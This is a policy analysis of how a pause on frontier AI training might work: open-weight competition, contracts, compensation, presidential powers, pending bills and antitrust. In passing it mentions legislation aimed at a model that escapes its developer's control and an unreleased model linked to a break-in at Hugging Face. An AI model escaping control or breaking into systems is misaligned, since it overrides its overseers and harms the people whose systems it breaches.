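Small developers might not be able to afford compliance. One Senate bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. The bill counts an open-source release as deployment, and developers who deploy without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*). But it applies only to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 17 times the compute used for Kimi K2.5. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would spare small companies because its binding duties fall on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

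The treaty would be much harder on them. Its approval rules start at 10^22 operations, which 16 H100 chips can perform in about a week. A developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Many university groups would probably use an existing model instead of training their own. Small models with a single purpose would be less restricted, since the treaty permits research on specific applications. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one that runs on a farmer's phone and diagnoses diseased cassava plants.

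Fear of liability could also deter legal releases. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Publishers of open weights can't monitor their users or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. In October 2026, researchers showed that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A developer that knew of such a result and published anyway might struggle to argue that it wasn't reckless.

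Investors would have their own reasons to oppose open release. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. During a training ban, Anthropic would have nothing newer to sell, so its income would depend on how long it could maintain prices for the last permitted models. Open release tends to push prices down because any cloud provider can sell the same model. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that providers bill for) for one of its models, while another company charged $0.18 for the same model, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

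Developers that publish their models' weights today might also stop doing so. If nobody could legally train a replacement, one of the last large models would be worth far more to its owner as a closed product. Alibaba already sells access to its large Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, although it has released smaller Qwen models openly.

### How far behind the best open models are

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026. He used an index that scores old and new models on a common scale, and for each open-weight model he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's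 Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The size of the gap depends partly on when it is measured. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93.

The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a much larger gap on the tests with private questions.

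| What the estimate compares | Gap |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

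Results on public and private tests probably differ because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The three-month figure may therefore make open models look better than they are. It also leaves out models that a laboratory keeps to itself, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos, so a laboratory could enter a pause with a much larger lead than its public products suggest.

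### Could open developers catch up during a pause?

The major open-weight releases that Raschka lists were between 64 and 175 days behind the leading models when they came out. If American laboratories stopped training for a year while Chinese developers continued, open developers moving at that pace would match the American models within about two to six months, and the best model available to the public might then be an open one. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

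Getting ahead would be harder than catching up. Some Chinese developers appear to train on the output of American models, a method called distillation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot did this with Claude, though he says it explains only part of Kimi K3's quality. Developers could keep copying a frozen model until they matched it, but after that they would have to find improvements themselves. They might also stop releasing their models openly once they had the world's best model to sell.

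If a treaty also bound Chinese developers, they would have to match today's models with less than a quarter of the compute that DeepSeek-V3.2 used. At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could match Kimi K2.5 within the treaty's compute limit about 19 months after that model's release, in roughly September 2027. It would take longer in practice, because the treaty would also restrict the research behind this progress. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, by contrast, open developers could use up to 17 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 did.

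Whatever the limit, people would keep the weights they already had, but they might not be able to run the largest models on unmonitored hardware. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored has 1.28 terabytes of chip memory, so users would have to compress the model further, use slower memory, or run it in a monitored data centre, where doing so would remain legal.

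Smaller models would be much harder to control. The best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the best overall on the index Mozilla used, where the leaders score in the low sixties. But small models also improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

### Who pays for open models?

Open models get a large share of use but a much smaller share of spending. On the developer platform Vercel, they handled more than half of text traffic in August 2026, yet Anthropic alone received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Yeni Şafak. A company that publishes its weights therefore usually needs another source of income.

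Moonshot sells subscriptions and has outside investors. It told them in July that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi quotes. Alibaba can pay for its models with money from its other businesses. American companies have different motives. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a researcher at Meta, thinks Nvidia and Microsoft publish models mostly for publicity and to get people using their technology. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* quotes his warning that such a decision often comes from a few researchers and "can change next week". He admits that nobody really knows why Chinese laboratories publish their models.

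Some money is public. A Swiss consortium trained a national model on state-funded supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

| Source of money | Pause in the United States only | Treaty that includes China |
|---|---|---|
| American technology companies | Covered for models above the limit | Covered |
| Chinese companies and their investors | Mostly not covered | Covered |
| Public programmes in other countries | Not covered | Covered if the country joins |
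| Cloud providers that host existing open models | Usually still legal | Legal in monitored data centres |

An American ban on funding, like the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, might stop American investors from buying Moonshot's shares, but it would not stop Chinese or Gulf investors. The US government could also try to limit the company's sales. By July, some officials wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists, according to Hindustan Times.

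A pause in the United States could increase demand for Chinese models. Customers would want newer models than the paused American developers could offer, and cloud providers with idle chips could host an open model without developing one. The Chinese developer Moonshot would not necessarily earn much from this. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue brings in more investment.

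A treaty would cut off most funding for new large models, but companies could still earn money by hosting old ones. Chip makers might have more reason to pay for small open models than they do now. If they sold fewer chips for training, they would need customers to buy more for other uses.

### The open-source objection of 2023

Some open-source advocates opposed a pause from the beginning. *Against an AI Research Moratorium*, a 2023 essay, warned that a pause would drive development into secrecy and that the most secretive groups would get the strongest AI first. It proposed a law that would make all code and training data public and make concealment a crime. The essay predicted that secret developers would then fall behind, as closed software projects often had, because everyone else would be sharing their work.

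One reader explained the difference in terms of speed. A secret project would compete with a large community that shares its results under compulsory openness, rather than with people who are banned from working at all. But the reader also pointed out that the secret project could use all of that public research and add its own discoveries. Others objected that publishing each advance would give malicious users the same tools as everyone else and leave the leading laboratory less time to fix safety problems before a competitor caught up.

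The objection assumes that wide access helps defenders at least as much as attackers. That is plausible for ordinary software, where many people can find and fix a fault, but much less so for biological weapons, which Barnett and Scher consider far easier to use than to defend against. They expect developers to release highly capable models openly if governments regulate lightly.

Open release would also make a pause harder to enforce. Someone who starts with published weights can skip pretraining, the most visible part of the work. Sixteen H100 chips could reach the treaty's limit on further training in as little as ten weeks, and a thousand could do it in little more than a day. A hidden project would therefore need far fewer chips to improve a strong open model than to train one from scratch. Every open release before a pause would give such projects a better starting point, so governments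 that expect a pause have a reason to restrict the most capable releases early.

### Published tests without published weights

Open weights are only one kind of openness. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A user can download such a model without knowing how its developer made it or which dangers the developer found.

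A company can also publish safety tests and keep the weights private. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish information about their systems, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In September, groups including ARI (2026), a US organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, asked the Senate to require independent evaluations both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. Neither proposal depends on anyone publishing weights.

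A pause could therefore end new open releases while the public learned more about closed models. With open weights, outside researchers can repeat a developer's tests, study the model's internal workings and look for faults without asking permission. But during a pause they could do this only with older or smaller models, unless the law also gave them access to closed ones. Under the treaty, inspectors could obtain a new model's weights and training data, but they would have to keep sensitive information confidential. Independent researchers would therefore have to rely on what the inspectors chose to publish.

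## Could a government stop the money too, and would a pause last?

A law banning large training runs would probably not mention Anthropic's contract with Amazon. Unless the companies agreed on new terms, a court would have to decide whether Anthropic still owed its minimum payments.

### When a ban excuses a company from paying

Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which lets a party suspend its duties if a listed event occurs, such as a war, flood or government order. American courts read these clauses narrowly. Many of the clauses also don't excuse missed payments, and a training ban would not itself prevent a developer from paying.

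Without such a clause, a company can plead impracticability. It must show that its duties have become illegal or extremely difficult to carry out because of an event both sides had assumed wouldn't happen. A new law can be such an event, but a training ban would outlaw training a model, not buying computing power.

Frustration of purpose applies when a company can still perform the contract but has lost its reason for doing so. In the English case *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms in London to watch the king's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession did not take place, and the court ruled that the man did not have to pay the rent he still owed.

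A developer's case would look more like *Lloyd v. Murphy*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1944. Murphy leased a site in Beverly Hills to sell new cars. A few months later, the federal government stopped nearly all new car sales because of the war. The owners offered to let him use the site for another business, but he left. The court held that he still owed the rent, because the site was still valuable and a car dealer in 1941 could have foreseen wartime restrictions. Anthropic could likewise still use its chips for inference during a pause. It would also struggle to argue that a pause was unforeseeable, because its chief executive has written two essays about slowing AI down.

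In the 1980s, natural gas pipelines tried to escape take-or-pay contracts in which they had promised to buy more gas than they could sell. Courts generally held that weak demand was no excuse, because the pipelines could still pay. But in *International Minerals & Chemical v. Llano* (1985), a federal appeals court released a potash producer that needed much less gas after changing its process to meet new pollution rules. The contract reduced the minimum purchase if the buyer was unable to take the gas for reasons beyond its control. An AI developer with customers waiting for more compute could hardly claim to be unable to take it.

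A partial reduction is more plausible. In 2020 Illinois closed restaurant dining rooms because of Covid-19 but still allowed takeaway. A bankruptcy court in Chicago decided that Hitz Restaurant Group could still use its kitchen, about a quarter of its space, and so owed at least a quarter of its rent. A developer might ask for a similar discount on the chips it had used for training. But unlike the restaurant, which couldn't quickly turn its dining room into a kitchen, the developer could start using those chips to serve its customers the same day.

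The claim would become stronger if the pause lasted for years and many chips stayed idle. Even then, a court might only postpone the payments until training could resume. Lenders often guard against all these arguments with a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which requires a company leasing equipment to pay whatever happens.

Congress could avoid much of this litigation by suspending minimum payments in the pause law. This has some precedent in *Home Building & Loan v. Blaisdell* (1934), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that let courts postpone foreclosures during the Depression. Suspending payments would move the loss to cloud providers and their lenders, who might then ask for relief of their own.

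### Whether owners could demand compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Seizing AI chips would almost certainly count as such a taking. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the raisins it required them to set aside.

A government does not always owe owners compensation when it only restricts how they use their property. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could move to more urgent work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the mine owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had never taken over the mines.

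The main precedent on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). A planning agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that the government automatically owed them money because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. The majority reasoned that a temporary ban doesn't make land worthless, because the value recovers when the ban ends.

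Courts must instead weigh how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. The majority also suggested that a moratorium lasting more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

Owners of AI chips would probably lose such a case if they could still sell inference. Even a very large loss in value may not entitle them to compensation. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a man whose land in Los Angeles, by his own account, fell in value from $800,000 to $60,000 when the city banned brickmaking there. That is a fall of more than 92%, compared with 69% for frontier laboratories' shares in McCluskey's central case.

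Chip owners have one argument that the Tahoe landowners lacked. The land was still there after 32 months, but a pause of that length would use up more than half of a five-year chip lease. If a government banned inference as well as training, owners could say that much of the loss was permanent.

Other countries may compensate companies more generously. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Its constitutional court upheld most of the phase-out law in 2016, but found that owners deserved compensation for some lost production rights and for investments made in reliance on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. By the same logic, a government that encouraged companies to build data centres and then stopped them from using the buildings would have a weaker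 defence against compensation claims than one that had warned of a pause in advance.

### Which money each tool would leave running

Lawyers would argue about these payments only if the chosen form of pause left companies with chips they couldn't use profitably. The table compares five tools.

| Tool | Sales to customers | Research and training | New chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Continue | Large runs stop, small ones continue | Continue if customers need them |
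| Cap on compute for AI research | Continue, and probably grow | Shrink to the cap | Continue if customers need them |
| Waiting period before using a new model for research | Continue | Continue with older models | Continue |
| Limit on chip production | Continue on existing chips, at higher prices | Continue on existing chips | Fall |
| Government purchase of chips | Fall as chips leave the market | Fall | Continue unless the government also limits production |

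A cap on research would tie the research budget to sales. In the AI Futures Project's example, at least 70% of a developer's compute must serve outside customers and at most 5% can go to capabilities research. The developer would therefore need 14 more chips serving customers for each chip it added to capabilities research. It could cut its prices to attract enough customers to use those chips. The group also worries that customers could help a company with training, for instance by generating training data and sending it back, so it would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

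A limit on chip production would stop payments that a training ban would leave in place. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it obeyed a government order in good faith. The buyer would not have to pay for the missing chips. Chip makers would lose sales, while companies that already owned chips would benefit from the shortage.

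Buying chips would compensate their owners directly, but it would be expensive. If the world had 20 million chips comparable to the H100, buying them all would cost $620 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each. That is a little less than Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on computing in a year. The owners could use the money to order replacements, so the purchase would achieve little without a limit on production.

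The government and the chips' owners could also dispute the price. If the government banned training first, the chips might lose much of their value before it bought them. American courts usually ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, so owners would ask for the price from before the ban.

### What a US president could do without Congress

The AI Futures Project says the US government could already make companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. A commenter on the project's blog disputed this, arguing that no existing law mentions training runs or how companies divide their compute. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists several laws that might support some government oversight, including the Defense Production Act, export rules and the International Emergency Economic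 Powers Act. But it concludes that a robust licensing regime "would almost certainly require new legislation".

The emergency powers act lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court weakened it in February 2026 by ruling six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that it does not authorise tariffs. The act is still better suited to restricting foreign investment than domestic training. The Treasury has used it to bar Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That rule, which took effect in January 2025, shows that a government can restrict funding according to the size of a training run.

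The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industrial supplies towards national defence. The reader on the AI Futures Project's blog said the act was meant to make factories produce more, and that courts would not let a president use it to cut data centres' output. This goes slightly too far, because Commerce Department rules under the act let officials order a company to stop or reduce production of an item, though usually to free supplies for something more urgent. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the act was an unlikely basis even for mandatory government vetting of models. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urges Congress to reconsider the act, arguing that presidents have already stretched it too far.

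If a president did use the Defense Production Act, it would protect companies from damages for anything they did or failed to do as a result of obeying an order, which could include breaking a contract. A developer that had to switch off its chips could cite this protection, but one that had only stopped training could still pay its suppliers without breaking the order, so the protection might not cover missed payments.

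Export law is the only one of these that a president has used against a frontier model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was an "is informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and takes effect without the usual public comment period. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lawfare considered the order's legal basis at least plausible on its face. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

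Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful that export rules apply. They cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the weights or code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The courts may not settle the question soon, because Commerce withdrew the order at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

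The order cut off sales of two models but didn't restrict training, so its financial effects were the opposite of a training ban's. Export law would work poorly for stopping an American team from training a model in the United States. It could still disrupt the work, because giving a foreign employee access to the weights probably counts as a release.

A president can also ask a company to hold back. Lau and colleagues report that in the same month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. A company that depends on government contracts and export licences has good reasons to agree, at least for a while.

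New legislation would be more likely to survive a court challenge but would take longer. The reader on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that it would take four to six years to pass a law, set up a regulator and write enforceable rules. Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

A new law would still have to respect free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would probably allow a licensing system for model releases, because the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights. They expect a ban on publishing AI research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. If courts rejected such a ban, better algorithms could keep shortening the delay a pause provides.

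### What the bills before Congress would allow

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to halt a dangerous model, but few of their bills deal with spending. The next table compares the bills' main terms, as of early December 2026, with those of Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | What officials could stop or slow | Main limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop them | Most measures start after 18 months | Discussion draft |
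| MONITOR Act | The release of an advanced model without approval | Approval applies to release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models; the July version also covered a company's AI development | No binding federal safety standards in the revised version | Introduced in July, since revised |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An AI system, by ordering a slowdown or shutdown | Covers only costly systems that earn large sums from customers | In committee |
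| Anthropic's draft | The release or use of a model | Only a federal judge can order it, at the Commerce Department's request | Privately shared with lawmakers |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards limiting investment. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the government's AI testing centre limit developers' "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most important input, so the centre could presumably cap the number of chips a company used for research. It could also require human oversight that would rule out fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and this power would apply almost at once.

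The other measures would take 18 months. A developer whose compute grew 2.2-fold a year would have more than three times as much by then. The delay would also encourage companies to finish large training runs early.

The original FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill sets a stricter test. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the model would have to threaten imminent and foreseeable harm of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety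 Bill* (2026) adds that all other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. Under that rule, officials could not stop a model with an order like the one in June unless a judge agreed.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore not cover a new model that a company used only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

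Defying an emergency order under that bill would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, so the largest fine would be around 11% of its revenue. A company that expected to lose most of its sales by obeying might find it cheaper to pay the fine, although officials could presumably also go to court.

Two other proposals would affect investors more directly. Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would cover funding as well as development. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would ban cross-equity stakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Google might have to separate its models from its data centres, and Nvidia might have to sell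 its shares in its customers. But the plan is only a framework and doesn't yet define an AI company.

Amodei's proposals would restrict less of the investment. He suggests a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days for powerful new models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar replied that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### How past investment creates opposition to a pause

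A company that has not yet built anything loses little from a ban, but a ban could threaten its survival once it has signed ten-year contracts and borrowed against them. Builders, utilities and lenders then also have reasons to oppose a pause, as do ordinary savers whose pension funds own AI shares. In 2025, Amodei cited the trillions of dollars of capital behind AI as an obstacle to stopping it.

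President Trump has adopted the investors' argument. He sees AI as an engine of the American stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). WLRN reports that when industry leaders called for a slowdown in September, he asked why they wanted regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

His opposition matters because he can veto a bill. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member voted, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They would usually need four Republican senators just to bring a bill to a vote.

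Investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025 from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. That is less than Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Companies with this much to lose can therefore afford to spend far more on lobbying if they think a pause is likely. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending on the 2028 elections to be far higher than in 2026.

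The industry funded both sides. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while those favouring safety did well. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues, though many may have been thinking of electricity bills.

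Companies would also disagree about which kind of pause to fight. A limit on chip production would hurt Nvidia but could raise the value of a cloud provider's existing machines. A training ban would hurt a new developer more than one that already had a leading model. So lobbying might change the form of a pause more easily than prevent one.

### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

AI labs might prefer to arrange a pause among themselves, but competitors who agree to limit output usually break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust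 waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

The subscribers have to show an agreement. Four chief executives have not necessarily agreed to do anything by each saying that AI should advance more slowly, and their companies kept releasing models. A signed pact to delay training would be much riskier legally, and a good motive might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association said that low bids would endanger the public.

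The law therefore favours a voluntary pause by one developer alone, which is the hardest kind to afford because that developer loses customers to its rivals.

Companies could avoid this problem in two ways. Antitrust law lets them lobby together for a law that makes everyone pause. The Defense Production Act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the act is meant to prepare the country for defence and increase production, so a court might not accept an agreement to produce less. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

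### Why continued revenue might help a pause last

Continued investment may make a pause easier to accept, though opponents also treat it as a weakness. If companies can keep serving customers while training stops, they can pay lenders and staff, and their customers keep the tools they already use. The government then faces fewer demands for compensation and less pressure from bankruptcies to end the pause.

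Established companies might profit from a freeze. In 1969, American cigarette makers offered to jointly stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements starting in January 1971, and the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell by about 30% that year. Woodrow Eckard concluded in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) that the ban had weakened competition and that profit margins had risen. Each company had been spending partly to keep up with the others, and after the ban new brands found it harder to attract smokers.

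AI laboratories also train new models partly to keep up with each other. If a third of Anthropic's compute goes to training that a ban would forbid, as in the earlier illustration, that training costs about $3.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic would save that money if it could cancel its chip contracts. Under take-or-pay contracts, it would save almost nothing and would have to find customers for the chips. A developer with flexible contracts could therefore gain from a freeze that would hurt one with long commitments.

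Any such profits would depend on who else had to stop. If Chinese or open-weight developers caught up with the frozen models, prices would fall and the protected companies would start lobbying for permission to train again. If profits were high, voters might see the pause as a favour to a few large companies, and start-ups would complain that the law had locked them out.

Nuclear testing shows how continued funding can help or harm a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium without inspections, but their weapons laboratories kept working. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, which it could not have done without preparing during the moratorium.

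The United States stopped testing again in September 1992, and this time the halt lasted for more than three decades. The Clinton administration promised the weapons laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for supercomputers, lasers and other ways to check old warheads without exploding them. This helped win the laboratory directors' support for a permanent ban. The end of the Cold War and the data from more than a thousand earlier American tests also mattered. But the laboratories had a well-funded alternative to testing, so their staff and budgets did not depend on ending the moratorium. AI developers could similarly turn to serving customers and doing safety research, if that work brought in enough money to cover what they already owed.
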